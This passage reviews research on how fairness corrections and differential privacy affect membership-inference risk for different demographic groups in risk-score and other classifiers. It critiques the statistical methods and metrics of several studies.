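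Suppose that, in a small group, a model correctly identifies half of the people who have a new arrest, both in the training data and among new cases. A constraint then requires it to identify 80 per cent of those in the training data. If the features contain no general pattern that would help, the model may learn details of a few individuals, and its rate among new cases may rise only to 55 per cent. An attacker could then guess that a person with a new arrest was in the training data whenever the model identifies them. This guess would be made correctly for 80 per cent of those who were in the data and wrongly for 55 per cent of those who were not. Before the constraint, the same attack would have been no better than chance.

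Suleymanov and colleagues found that correcting unfairness does not always raise the risk of membership attacks. They tested five corrections on ten versions of six datasets, including COMPAS and German credit, and ran three kinds of membership attack on each combination of group and outcome. Exponentiated gradient lowered the risk for random forests but did poorly on decision trees and neural networks. Reweighing usually lowered the risk slightly, while the disparate impact remover sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

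Subgroup size mattered more consistently. The smallest subgroups were generally the easiest to detect, whatever the correction. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this by calculating how much one person's record affects the model's prediction for that person. The effect is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the person's group if the model learns about each group mainly from its own members. This is only partly true of COMPAS, where the same features predict rearrest in every group.

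Differential privacy brought most attacks to within 2 percentage points of chance (50 per cent). The paper reports an exception for private random forests on COMPAS. Attacks on white defendants with a new arrest, the smallest subgroup, stayed within that range under only one of five "mitigators" at ε = 3 and under none at ε = 5. The paper calls this a compounded disadvantage because the forests also became much worse at predicting these defendants' outcomes.

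The evidence for this is weak. One of the five "mitigators" is the uncorrected model and another gives identical results to it, so only four of the tests are distinct. The paper's table also contradicts its claim that the other subgroups stayed protected at every ε. White defendants without a new arrest were outside the range in all five tests at ε = 3 and inside it at ε = 5, although a smaller ε should protect them better.

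Chance could produce much of this pattern. The attack tries many cutoffs on the model's loss and keeps the one that best separates members from non-members. If it tried every possible cutoff on 250 members and 250 non-members, it would succeed 52.8 per cent of the time on average even if the model revealed nothing. With 700 of each, the figure would be 51.7 per cent. A limit of 52 per cent can therefore make small subgroups look exposed and large ones look safe. Suleymanov and colleagues cite the small variation over 20 runs as evidence that their results are stable, but averaging over runs does not remove an error that always goes in the same direction. An auditor should choose the cutoff on one set of records and measure the attack's success on another.

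### Evening out the risk of detection

All groups in a private model have the same formal guarantee, but in practice an attacker can still find it easier to detect one group's records in the training data. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* measures this by training 400 models on random selections of the records. For each record, it compares the loss in models trained with and without that record. A group's exposure is the attacker's average advantage over guessing, where 0 per cent means no better than guessing and 100 per cent means certain detection.

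This choice of attack can change the conclusion. On handwritten digits, DP-SGD appeared to widen the gap between the most and least exposed digits from 2.5 to 2.6 percentage points when measured with an older attack that uses one loss cutoff for all records. With a separate cutoff for each record, DP-SGD narrowed the gap from 4.9 to 3.5 points.

The paper also found that groups whose gradients contribute more to training tend to be more exposed. Its method therefore gives these groups a lower clipping limit. It adds noise to the gradient figures before using them to set the limits. The next table shows the results at ε = 10.

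| Data | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, adjusted | Exposure gap, ordinary | Exposure gap, DP-SGD | Exposure gap, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.9% | 84.9% | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Law students | 89.7% | 89.6% | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Face photographs | 86.8% | 84.6% | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| Handwritten digits | 94.5% | 92.6% | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 |

The exposure gap narrowed on all four datasets. On Adult and the law student data, which most resemble risk-score data, the gap was below one percentage point even without differential privacy, so the practical benefit is small.

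The method could also conflict with attempts to equalise accuracy, because a lower clipping limit protects an exposed group better but may make the model worse at predicting that group's outcomes. The paper reports that its method did not widen gaps in accuracy or demographic parity, but its main experiments do not include COMPAS or loan data.

### A ratio that mixes predictions with exposure

Naidu combines fairness and privacy in one number for each group by dividing the group's rate of positive predictions by its overfitting gap (accuracy on training data minus accuracy on new data). A difference in this ratio between groups is meant to show that one group both gets worse decisions and gives up more privacy.

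In Naidu's COMPAS results at ε = 5, the overfitting gap is 0.0065 both for Black defendants and for everyone else. The simple membership attack would therefore be right at most about 50.3 per cent of the time for either group, if half of the records tested were members. Since both groups' rates are divided by the same gap, any difference between the ratios comes entirely from the predictions. If the model flagged 50 per cent of Black defendants and 27 per cent of the others, for example, the ratios would be 77 and 42. The first is 1.85 times the second, just as 50 is 1.85 times 27, so the ratio adds nothing here to the already known demographic parity gap.

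The ratio is also very sensitive to small errors in the overfitting gap. With about 2,160 training and 926 test records in each group, a gap averaged over 50 random splits has a margin of error of about ±0.005, almost as large as the gap. In the example, lowering the second group's gap from 0.0065 to 0.0035 would raise its ratio from 42 to 77 and remove the difference between the groups.

The ratio has a more basic problem when a positive prediction means rearrest. More positive predictions raise it and more exposure lowers it, so two disadvantages can cancel out. A group with 50 per cent flagged and an overfitting gap of 0.02 has the same ratio, 25, as a group with 25 per cent flagged and a gap of 0.01, although the second group is better off in both respects.

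Equal overfitting gaps do not prove equal exposure, because accuracy ignores how confident the model is about each person. But when Suleymanov and colleagues attacked their private COMPAS networks at ε = 8 with a stronger method that uses the models' confidence, the results were within 2 percentage points of chance for every combination of race and outcome. On this evidence, the double disadvantage at ε = 5 is a difference only in prediction rates, not in exposure. Reporting prediction rates and attack results separately, with a margin of error for each, would have made that clear.
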